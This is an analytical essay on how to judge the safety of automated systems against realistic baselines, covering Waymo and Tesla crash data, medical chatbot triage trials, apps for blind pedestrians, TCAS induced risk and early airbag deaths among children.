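Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers around them, including drunk and distracted ones. It defends this choice by saying that the aim is to measure how its cars change the status quo. That is reasonable, because drunk drivers are part of the status quo. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend needs a comparison with sober drivers.

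Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If removing these factors prevented all of those crashes, with no overlap, the human fatal crash rate would fall by about 54%, which gives a rough upper limit. Automatic emergency braking would have a smaller effect. Waymo says it halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would cut the total by around 12%.

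The next table applies these percentages to all crashes. It includes a hypothetical train or bus that injures a tenth as many people per mile as a car with an average driver.

| Alternative | A robotaxi 10% safer than the average driver | A robotaxi 82% safer than the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 10% fewer crashes | 82% fewer |
| The same driver with automatic braking | 3% more | 79% fewer |
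| Sober, attentive driver | 94% more | 61% fewer |
| Train or bus (hypothetical) | 9 times as many injuries | 1.8 times as many |

A car that is 10% safer than average is safer than only the least safe alternative, while Waymo is safer than every alternative except good public transport. The Swiss Re study supports the second row of the table. When it compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions fell only to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

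Robotaxis can take passengers from public transport and so add to traffic. Waymo says it would have to increase driving by more than 80% to do net harm, but the threshold implied by its own figures is much higher. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive more than five times the miles they replaced before total injury crashes rose. For injury crashes to fall, then, more than 18% of Waymo's miles must replace human driving. Nearly half of its miles in California are driven without passengers, so more than about a third of its passenger miles there must come from people who would otherwise have gone by car. That is probably true of a taxi service today, but it would be worth checking if fares dropped enough to compete with the bus.

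Zipper also compares robotaxis with cheaper ways to make roads safer, such as devices that stop cars from speeding, automatic traffic cameras, narrower lanes and protected cycle paths. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Waymo answers that these measures are compatible with its cars and that private investors pay for the cars. This is a convincing argument for letting Waymo operate, but a weaker one when a city is deciding how to use its own money and attention. Zipper worries that officials will put off unpopular street changes in the hope that technology will make them unnecessary.

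Engineers face the same choice when they set a safety target. ISO 21448 is an international standard for driving systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. It allows several kinds of benchmark, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). In the standard's example, the rate at which an automatic braking system brakes for no reason must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the miles people drive in a year by the number of such collisions, and the result determines how many miles of testing are needed. Under the zero-failure rule, a benchmark twice as strict requires twice as many miles, so developers have a financial reason to prefer an easy one.

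The benchmark also changes over time. American traffic deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but Scanlon and colleagues put the 2024 rate at 1.20. For a company deciding whether to install an update, the relevant comparison may be the version already on the road rather than human drivers.

### When the software changes

The miles calculation assumes that the cars' failure rate stays constant, but Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Betschinske and colleagues list a constant failure rate and independent failures among the assumptions behind the standard's statistics. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor agreed with Koopman that such assumptions are "normally wrong" but thought them useful for showing how optimistic a claim is even under the best conditions.

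Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because bad software could suddenly turn a safe car into a "death machine". Waymo says that splitting its miles by software version would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it tests every new version before release.

When a software update resets the safety evidence, the time needed to rebuild it depends on which harm one wants to rule out. Over the 4 million miles Waymo drives each week, human drivers in the same cities would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo has about three. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a week. For serious injuries, the zero-failure rule requires about 14 million miles, or between three and four weeks. For deaths it requires 69 weeks, by which time Waymo will have changed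 the software again.

Resetting the safety record to zero with each new version is probably too strict, because a new version usually shares most of its code, sensors and training with the last one, so a good record for one is some evidence about the other. The contributor to the mailing list had worked with colleagues on how much a given amount of driving should add to engineers' existing confidence. But crash totals are a poor way to detect a narrow fault. Cummings suggested that a flawed update might explain why Waymos began passing stopped school buses, a suggestion Waymo declined to address directly. A car can pass many stopped buses before it hits a child, and its injury rate won't reveal the fault until then.

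### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla has published safety comparisons for years, mostly for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steer and brake while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla counted one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against a national average of one for every 702,000 miles, an apparent ninefold advantage.

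Much of Autopilot's apparent safety advantage may come from where people use it. Suppose drivers crash once every 3 million miles on freeways and once every 500,000 miles on other streets. If they turn on a driving aid only on freeways, the miles with the aid will look six times as safe as the rest even if it prevents no crashes. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and the company mainly counted crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure included many milder ones. Tesla's more recent figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) give separate results for driving off the highway, which addresses part of the problem of comparing different roads.

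None of this can separate the software's performance from the human supervisor's. A low crash rate may mean that the software drives well or that people correct it in time, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Waymo's figures, by contrast, come from cars with nobody at the wheel.

Tesla also runs robotaxis, but on a much smaller scale. An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that "there isn't sufficient data available" to draw any conclusions about them or about Amazon's Zoox robotaxis. Tesla's robotaxis may turn out to be very safe, but Waymo's record is no evidence of that. A regulator who accepts "robotaxis are safer than people" as a general finding would be crediting Tesla with Waymo's safety record.

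### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

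If that is right, the difference is important, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car at 14 mph hits with more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. The claim is also plausible, because software that monitors every direction can start braking a few tenths of a second before a person does. Waymo chose a demanding baseline here, since many real drivers are not fully attentive.

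But the comparison seems to assume that the human driver would have been approaching at the same speed as the Waymo. Some drivers would have slowed down before any child appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

The physics of braking gives an idea of how much that would have helped. For a given braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. For the Waymo, that difference was:

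17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a Waymo going slightly under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked just as hard from the same point. For the human in Waymo's model, the difference is 17² − 14² = 93, which puts the threshold at 9.6 mph. The real threshold for a human is higher, because a slower car also covers less ground while the driver reacts. A careful parent driving past the double-parked cars at 10 mph would probably not have hit the child. A driver going 25 mph would have hit the child at 23 mph or more.

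So Waymo's claim is probably true of an attentive driver going 17 mph, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been going that fast. Waymo controls the car's speed, and driving a 100-metre stretch outside a school at 12 mph instead of 17 takes only five to six seconds longer.

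## Does the argument get stronger when the alternative is no help at all?

A city that keeps Waymo's cars out still has human drivers, buses and taxis. Developers of medical chatbots and of apps that describe the world to blind people can make a case that sounds stronger. Many of their users have nobody else to ask, so even a fairly unreliable tool might do more good than harm.

The shortage of doctors behind this claim is real. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. People in richer countries also struggle to see a doctor. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a medical journal commentary arguing that patients use chatbots because the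 health system is failing them, and not simply because they like the technology. *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, by youcanknowthings, reports that the American health official Mehmet Oz has even suggested that AI avatars could meet health needs in rural areas.

Sometimes the alternative is no help at all. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* quotes a relative who said the family had almost let the man "sleep through a stroke".

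### The hidden premise

The "better than nothing" argument depends on the user otherwise having no help. Suppose a chatbot advises someone with worsening asthma to see a doctor tomorrow, when they should go to hospital now. If they were going to stay in bed anyway, the chatbot has failed to remove an existing danger, which is an unresolved risk. If they were about to leave for the hospital, it has caused the delay, which is an induced risk. The developer usually can't tell which kind of user received the same advice.

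Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people with a developing emergency get to hospital in time if they have nobody to ask, 60% do if they ask a chatbot, and 90% do if they call a nurse. Of 1,000 chatbot users with such an emergency, 800 would otherwise have had nobody to ask and 200 would have called a nurse. The chatbot gets 240 more of the first group to hospital in time, but 60 of the second group arrive too late because they asked it instead of calling a nurse.

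On these numbers, the chatbot does far more good than harm, and withholding it would be a mistake. But a chatbot that referred people to a nurse line where one was available would keep the 240 benefits and avoid most of the 60 harms. If fewer than half of the users had nobody to ask, the original chatbot would do more harm than good.

Even where doctors are scarce, "no help at all" is often the wrong baseline. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions that health care could treat occur among people who had already reached the health system. Those patients had access to care but needed better care than they got.

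### A second opinion for clinicians

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used AI to address that problem. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. A tool called AI Consult sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore it.

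*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

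Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial that mainly measured patient outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Because the groups had different mixes of clinics, the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, and then estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range was 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

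That still makes a decent case for using the tool. Model fees were about four cents per patient, which comes to about $8 per avoided failure if the best estimate is right. A clinician still sees every patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician called Njeri, who credits AI Consult with catching a child's heart problem and says the child otherwise "would have just gone home".

The evidence on rare harms is weaker. Reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool among roughly 4,700 patients. By the zero-failure rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless miles, that result excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,600. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so the trial alone can't exclude a serious harm every day or two. There were slightly fewer deaths and hospital admissions with the tool (14 against 17), but Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in such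 rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

A trial at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, may partly explain why the records improved so much more than the patients did. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers write a care plan for each of 660 patients, get feedback from a language model and revise the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The trial ran from January to May 2025, so the model is now old.

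The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had met the patients disagreed, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, while useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

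Academic doctors who saw only the written notes judged that the AI's feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 points for 59 selected patients. The treating physicians put the reduction for the same patients at about 4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have understood long-term risks better, especially from high blood pressure, or that the treating physicians knew things about the patients that were not in the notes. Either way, the Kano results are a reason to give less weight to the 2025 findings from Nairobi, which also relied on reviewers reading notes.

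The results also raise doubts about whether clinicians can act as a safeguard. The model's recommendations were about as likely to move the health workers' tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although reporting one meant extra paperwork.

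The officers in Nairobi seem to have had the opposite problem, too often failing to follow good advice. An expert panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 20% of them, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about the alerts were unjustified. Clinicians can only check a tool's advice if they can tell good advice from bad, and those who most need a second opinion may find that hardest.

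### Chatbots without a clinician

A patient using a chatbot at home usually knows even less. Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

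Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 45%, no better than the control group on either measure. Users left out important details and did not reliably pick the right suggestion from the ones they received.

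The control group matters here because its members had other sources of help. Most people who can reach a chatbot can also reach a search engine or a health service website, and in this trial those worked at least as well. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean's result means a developer can't show this by testing the model alone.

The form of an answer can also make it hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot advice to patients, describes a user who writes only that they feel dizzy and gets a reply that combines self-care tips, emergency warnings and a request for more information. Each part may be correct, but the user still doesn't know what to do now. A short question might help more, because dizziness with one-sided weakness would be an emergency, while dizziness after a skipped meal probably would not.

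### How often do chatbots underrate emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The widely reported result was that it underrated 52% of emergencies, typically by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

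That figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' extra test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, ChatGPT Health underrated none of 128. A journal reviewer also pointed out that the 16 variants made little difference to the answers, so the 64 emergency responses are closer to four cases asked repeatedly.

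The asthma result still matters, though. Another reviewer argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot, which is probably true of a severe allergic reaction. But someone who has been wheezing for 12 hours and can still speak in full sentences may well ask a chatbot, and ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated that ability to speak as reassuring.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six newer models and found that the failure rate depended heavily on how the models had to answer. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) later tested models on 150 questions about breathing problems, including 50 emergencies. Respiratory physicians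 graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Test | Models | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, January 2026 | ChatGPT Health, running GPT-5 mini | 52% of asthma and diabetes cases, 0% of four classic emergencies |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% with the original format, 21% with a patient-style message and one-letter answer, 50% in free text |
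| Xiao and colleagues, July 2026 | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 8%, 16% and 22% respectively |

The tests used different cases, so the lower figures in July don't prove that chatbots have improved. Even the best model in July underrated 4 of 50 emergencies. Chatbots are now known to underrate asthma attacks and other breathing emergencies, and developers can test for this before every release.

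In every free-text failure behind the 50% figure, the model had recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department. Many answers also told the patient when to seek more urgent care. "See a doctor today" may be nearly as good as "go to hospital" for someone with a good local clinic, but it is close to useless for someone with no doctor. The advice therefore depends on the help that "better than nothing" assumes is missing. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding a sentence about difficulty getting care made no clear difference to how often ChatGPT Health underrated a case.

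Excessive caution also does more harm where care is scarce. ChatGPT Health advised 65% of patients who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor. An unnecessary visit may mean a day's travel and lost wages for someone in a remote village, compared with a wasted afternoon in a city.

Better help can also be available by phone. In seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health's crisis message appeared in only 41 of 224 conversations. In one scenario, where the patient had identified a method, the message appeared all 16 times when the prompt described only symptoms and history, and never when it also included normal medical data such as lab results. It is hard to argue that a chatbot is better than nothing if it fails to show a suicidal user where to find a crisis service.

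### Do chatbots displace doctors?

Nobody has good figures on how many users skip better care. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people follow chatbot advice mostly measured intentions rather than behavior. Participants in experiments said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot than a physician, which is mildly reassuring.

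What patients do can differ a lot from what a tool advises. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another review, includes a study in which 53% of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. None of the studies in that review reported a serious harm caused by AI triage, but most were too small for this to be very informative.

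A product's features can suggest who uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). A person with records to share has seen a doctor at some point, and may be able to see one again. OpenAI could defend the feature by saying it helps these patients understand their results, but not by saying they have no one else to turn to.

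Governments can also displace better help. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic significantly improved care and patients' outcomes. A physician costs far more than four cents a patient, so a health ministry may reasonably start with the software, but it would be a mistake to treat the software as a reason not to hire the physician.

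### Crossing the street

For blind pedestrians, having no help often means not knowing whether the walk signal is on. In *A New Accessible Pedestrian Signal for Blind Travelers* (2023), Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer who travels with a guide dog, points out that most street corners lack signals that people can hear or feel. Girma was trying OKO, a free app that reads the signal through the phone's camera and then beeps and vibrates. Girma called the prospect "liberation", and also asked how reliable the app was.

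Blind people already cross at those corners. Jackson, in *Does OKO Have the Green Light in the Blindness Community?*, notes that they generally find their way by hearing and touch, often with a white cane. The existing risks are considerable. *Pedestrian Safety*, published by the guide dog school The Seeing Eye, explains that a pedestrian may have to press a button to get enough time to cross, and that a blind person may not know when the walk signal has come on. An app that reads the signal can tell them while they keep listening to the traffic. If the app misses a signal, the user is roughly as safe as they were without it, but if it reports a walk signal that isn't there, it creates a new danger. False "walk" signals therefore deserve a much stricter limit than missed ones.

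Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers and an AI that describes images, is more restrictive. In its *Terms of Service* (2023), the company tells users not to cross the street with the app, whether a volunteer or the AI is describing the scene, and not to use it in place of a cane or guide dog. Users must not rely on the AI for medical matters such as reading a prescription dosage. The company warns that the AI may describe things that aren't in the picture, and suggests asking a human when the answer matters. Its advertising is less cautious, promoting the AI for everything "from reading labels to exploring new places".

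Labels and streets differ partly in what a user can check. If the AI misreads the date on a milk carton, the user can smell the milk. If it misreads a dosage, the user usually has time to ask a volunteer or pharmacist to read the label. At a crossing, the sound of traffic is a useful check on the app, but the user has only seconds. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026) recommend using the cane or dog throughout, which also means the app supplements the older aid.

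User satisfaction is weak evidence that AI image descriptions are accurate, because someone who can't see the picture may never discover a mistake. In comments collected by the American Foundation for the Blind, most people were very positive about the descriptions, while 14.5% mentioned a drawback such as inconsistency. One participant valued them but would not rely on them for "crucial tasks that require a high degree of reliability". The company didn't have to withdraw the service for this participant to make that sensible distinction.

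This is a good reason not to deny blind adults a tool in order to protect them. Without it they still cross the road, but with less information. They also take most of the risk themselves, although a driver who swerves to avoid them has not chosen to share it. They need the developer to answer Girma's question, preferably with separate error rates for false "walk" signals and missed ones, in daylight, rain and darkness.

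Medical tools often lack this justification. When a parent asks a chatbot about a wheezing child, the parent chooses the tool and the child bears the risk. Penda's patients did not choose GPT-4o either. For the 2025 study, an ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form, but patients in the later trial gave written consent specifically to take part.

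## Can a lower average justify harm to particular people?

Suppose every car in the United States became driverless tomorrow, and road deaths fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. Suppose also that every person killed was a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses the example in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* to show that safety requires more than a positive risk balance.

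These cars would kill more pedestrians than American drivers did in 2022 (7,522). They would also kill nearly six times as many children as died in traffic in 2006 (1,721 aged 4 to 15, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*). Koopman guesses that headlines about robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren would leave little attention for any about 30,000 lives saved.

That is probably right as a prediction of what the public will accept, which is the subject of much of Koopman's essay, but the public could be mistaken. Whether people should accept a system depends partly on who is worse off than before, and on whether the system caused the harm or merely failed to prevent it.

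### Hot spots and risk transfer

Koopman defines a risk hot spot as a pattern of incidents with an identifiable common characteristic. The incidents may share a type of victim, such as children or construction workers, or a type of situation, such as flooded roads or emergency scenes. Koopman points out that the industry relies on the same idea when it boasts that computers never drive drunk, because drunk driving is a hot spot for human drivers.

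*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) describes how Koopman's team tested a widely used computer vision system and found that it had trouble detecting people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise added, it missed them through long stretches of video in which any human could see them. The clothes that road workers wear to be seen made them harder for the system to detect. This failure would barely affect an average over all pedestrians, because few pedestrians wear such clothes.

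A hot spot doesn't always involve a risk transfer, which lowers the danger for some people and raises it for others. Waymo's injury crashes, for example, are concentrated in rear-end collisions, but it has fewer of those than human drivers do. Any system that eliminates most kinds of accident will have its accidents clustered in the kinds that remain. Engineers can use this clustering to see where to look for improvements, but a risk transfer is a stronger objection to a system because it leaves some people worse off than before.

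In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk, but the risk to pedestrians triples. About 22,600 pedestrians would then die each year, still far fewer than the 40,000 people who die on the roads now. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes a milder case from the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable". It also cites a 2020 European Commission report, which recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

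Risk can also move between generations. If a company tests dangerous cars today so that safe ones arrive sooner, present road users take the risk and future ones get most of the benefit.

Waymo has reduced injury crashes with pedestrians by more than its overall average, so there is no sign that harm has been transferred onto pedestrians as a whole. A transfer onto a smaller group is much harder to detect. The zero-failure rule requires about 275 million miles for deaths overall, so it requires more than 27 billion for a group that accounts for 1% of deaths. Crash totals will therefore not reveal a transfer onto wheelchair users or road workers until a great many of them have been harmed. A direct test like the one with the yellow vests can find the problem before release.

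### Separate limits instead of one total

Koopman proposes that a driverless car should have to meet several constraints, each with its own threshold:

- It does no more total harm than comparable human-driven cars (positive risk balance).
- It avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver would.
- It does not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- It has no unrepaired defect of the kind that leads to a recall.
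- It obeys the rules of the road, with justified exceptions.
- It does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
- It conforms to the industry's own safety standards.
- It does not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from trains.

Koopman takes the approach from Herbert Simon, who suggested almost 80 years ago that people should often look for an option that meets every requirement instead of maximising a single number. People shut in a room need both air and water, and extra air does not make up for a lack of water. Once a car meets all the requirements, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

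The constraints cover different problems. If every car drove like an average 18-year-old, a regulator might find no particular defect that would justify a recall, but the roads would be more dangerous, so the cars would fail the first constraint. The cars in the school-crossing example easily meet the first constraint but fail most of the others.

However, a strict limit that banned any increase in risk to cyclists would rule out a car that killed one additional cyclist, even if it saved 30,000 people. Koopman avoids this result by objecting only to a "substantive" increase. But then somebody has to decide how many additional deaths are substantive, which is the trade-off between groups that Koopman wanted to avoid. The constraints are still an improvement if regulators set the thresholds openly before release, because a company then can't decide after an accident that its good average makes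 up for it.

### How engineers separate the two kinds of harm

Aviation engineers can measure the harm a system causes (induced risk) separately from the harm it fails to prevent (unresolved risk).

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. As Kuchar recounts, Congress made such a system compulsory on large airliners after a mid-air collision near Cerritos, California, in 1986. Engineers judge it by its risk ratio:

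risk ratio = risk with the system / risk without it

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters between aircraft and found a risk ratio of 1.59% for version 7.1 of TCAS when both crews followed its instructions. That means fewer than two near-collisions for every 100 that would have happened without TCAS.

To split the ratio, engineers compare each simulated encounter with what would have happened if TCAS had not been there. Drumm (1996) describes this method, and counts a near-collision when the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically. If they would have come that close anyway, TCAS has left the risk unresolved. If they would have passed safely without it, TCAS has induced the near-collision. So:

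risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / near-collisions without the system

Here are two invented systems, each tested on 100,000 encounters, of which 1,000 would be near-collisions without any system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions prevented | 910 | 980 |
| Unresolved | 90 | 20 |
| Induced | 10 | 80 |
| Risk ratio | 9% + 1% = 10% | 2% + 8% = 10% |

Although System B is better at preventing the collisions it was built to prevent, it endangers 80 pairs of aircraft that would have passed each other safely. It turns only about one in 1,200 safe encounters into a near-collision, but there are 99,000 safe encounters.

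From the split, engineers can also see how much they could gain by having the system act less often. System B could have avoided all 80 induced near-collisions by giving no instruction. If its engineers found a pattern behind them and suppressed the instruction in those situations, its risk ratio could fall to 2%. The same improvement to System A would only lower its ratio to 9%. The international safety objectives for these systems set upper limits on both unresolved and induced collisions.

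Collisions caused by TCAS are a recognised problem. Tang, Piera and Guasch model how one of its instructions can lead to a collision in congested airspace. In July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend, but the passenger jet's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. If the cargo plane had carried no TCAS and stayed level, the planes might well have missed each other.

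Version 7.0 of TCAS failed to reverse its instructions when one aircraft moved the wrong way. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010), version 7.1 would probably have prevented the Überlingen collision. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that in the standard case, where both crews obey, the new version lowered the risk ratio only from 1.61% to 1.59%. It reduced risk more in simulations with different equipment or pilot responses. Anyone who looked only at the standard case could have concluded that the repair was hardly worth making.

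It is harder to separate prevented crashes from induced ones for driverless cars, because nobody can replay a real street without the robotaxi. Waymo had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. It may have prevented 841 crashes and induced none, or prevented all 1,024 and induced 183 new ones. Individual crashes are sometimes easier to classify. A human driver might also have hit the woman whom another car threw into the path of the Cruise robotaxi, but the robotaxi then dragged her, which was an induced harm.

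A low total can also hide induced harm when a developer sells two features together. Suppose automatic braking cuts crashes by 20%, and self-driving software then increases them by 12%. The car still crashes about 10% less often than one with neither feature, but its owner would be safer with the software off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one automated driving feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

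### Airbags

By January 2009, frontal airbags in the United States had saved an estimated 28,244 lives and killed 296 people in otherwise survivable crashes, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). Those killed were 191 children, 92 drivers (many of them short) and 13 adult passengers. NHTSA now estimates that airbags have saved more than 50,000 lives over 30 years.

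That is about 95 lives saved for each person killed, but the ratio was much worse for passengers in the early years. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers, and it knew of 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, shows how unevenly the harm was distributed. The following figures are for people in seats with the original airbags, between 1990 and 2003:

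| Front-seat occupant | Deaths in frontal crashes | Deaths caused by the airbag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |
| Passenger aged 13 or over | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Child aged 11–12 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Child aged 6–10 | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| Child aged 1–5 | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| Infant under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% |

These airbags more than tripled an infant's risk of dying in a frontal crash and more than doubled the risk for children aged 1 to 5. They halved the risk for children aged 11 and 12.

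Early airbags killed some children because they inflated with so much force. An airbag has to inflate in less than a twentieth of a second, and engineers made the early ones strong enough to catch a large adult without a seat belt. Fewer than 15% of Americans wore belts in the early 1980s, and the federal crash test included an unbelted dummy. A baby in a rear-facing seat was always close to the airbag, and hard braking could throw an unbelted child against it just before it went off. About 60% of the people airbags saved were not wearing belts. In effect, the design transferred some risk from unbelted adults to children, although most of the children who died were also unbelted or wrongly belted.

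Officials had reason to expect this kind of harm. In 1972 and 1974, researchers had published laboratory work on the danger to children near an airbag. Later analyses were optimistic about almost everyone except infants, and NHTSA concluded in 1980 that "on balance" airbags would protect small children. In 1991 it warned parents never to put a rear-facing seat in front of an airbag, but as late as May 1995 it told the public that airbags gave most children excellent protection. NHTSA knew about the hazard but badly underestimated how many children it affected.

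In October 1995, NHTSA began urging parents to put children in the back seat. It also required stronger warning labels and allowed switches that turn the passenger airbag off, first in vehicles without a suitable back seat and later in others whose owners had a good reason. In March 1997 it relaxed the crash test so that manufacturers could use weaker airbags. By September 2006 every new car had to have airbags that stay off or inflate gently when a child or small adult is too close.

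The weaker airbags of 1998 and 1999 killed 83% fewer children than the original ones, for the same number of vehicles over the same years. Children's overall risk of death in frontal crashes fell by 45%, and drivers were just as safe as before, as far as Kahane could measure. Parents also changed their behaviour. The share who thought it was safe for a child of 8 or under to sit in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% in 2002. Confirmed airbag deaths fell from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008.

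Withdrawing airbags would have been a serious mistake. If regulators had disconnected all of them at the end of 1996, they would have prevented the 222 airbag deaths that NHTSA counted after that date, but about 26,600 people whom airbags saved would have died. The 28,244 lives that airbags saved still don't justify the original design, because weaker airbags protected adults about equally well. Most of the children killed by airbags would probably have lived if manufacturers had installed the weaker ones from the start.

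In 1997, NHTSA couldn't be sure that weaker airbags would save more people than they killed. It thought they might increase deaths among unbelted adults by anything from almost nothing to 16%. At the upper end, the change would have killed far more adults than it saved children. The agency went ahead anyway, so it may have given the children's deaths extra weight.

### Counting lives

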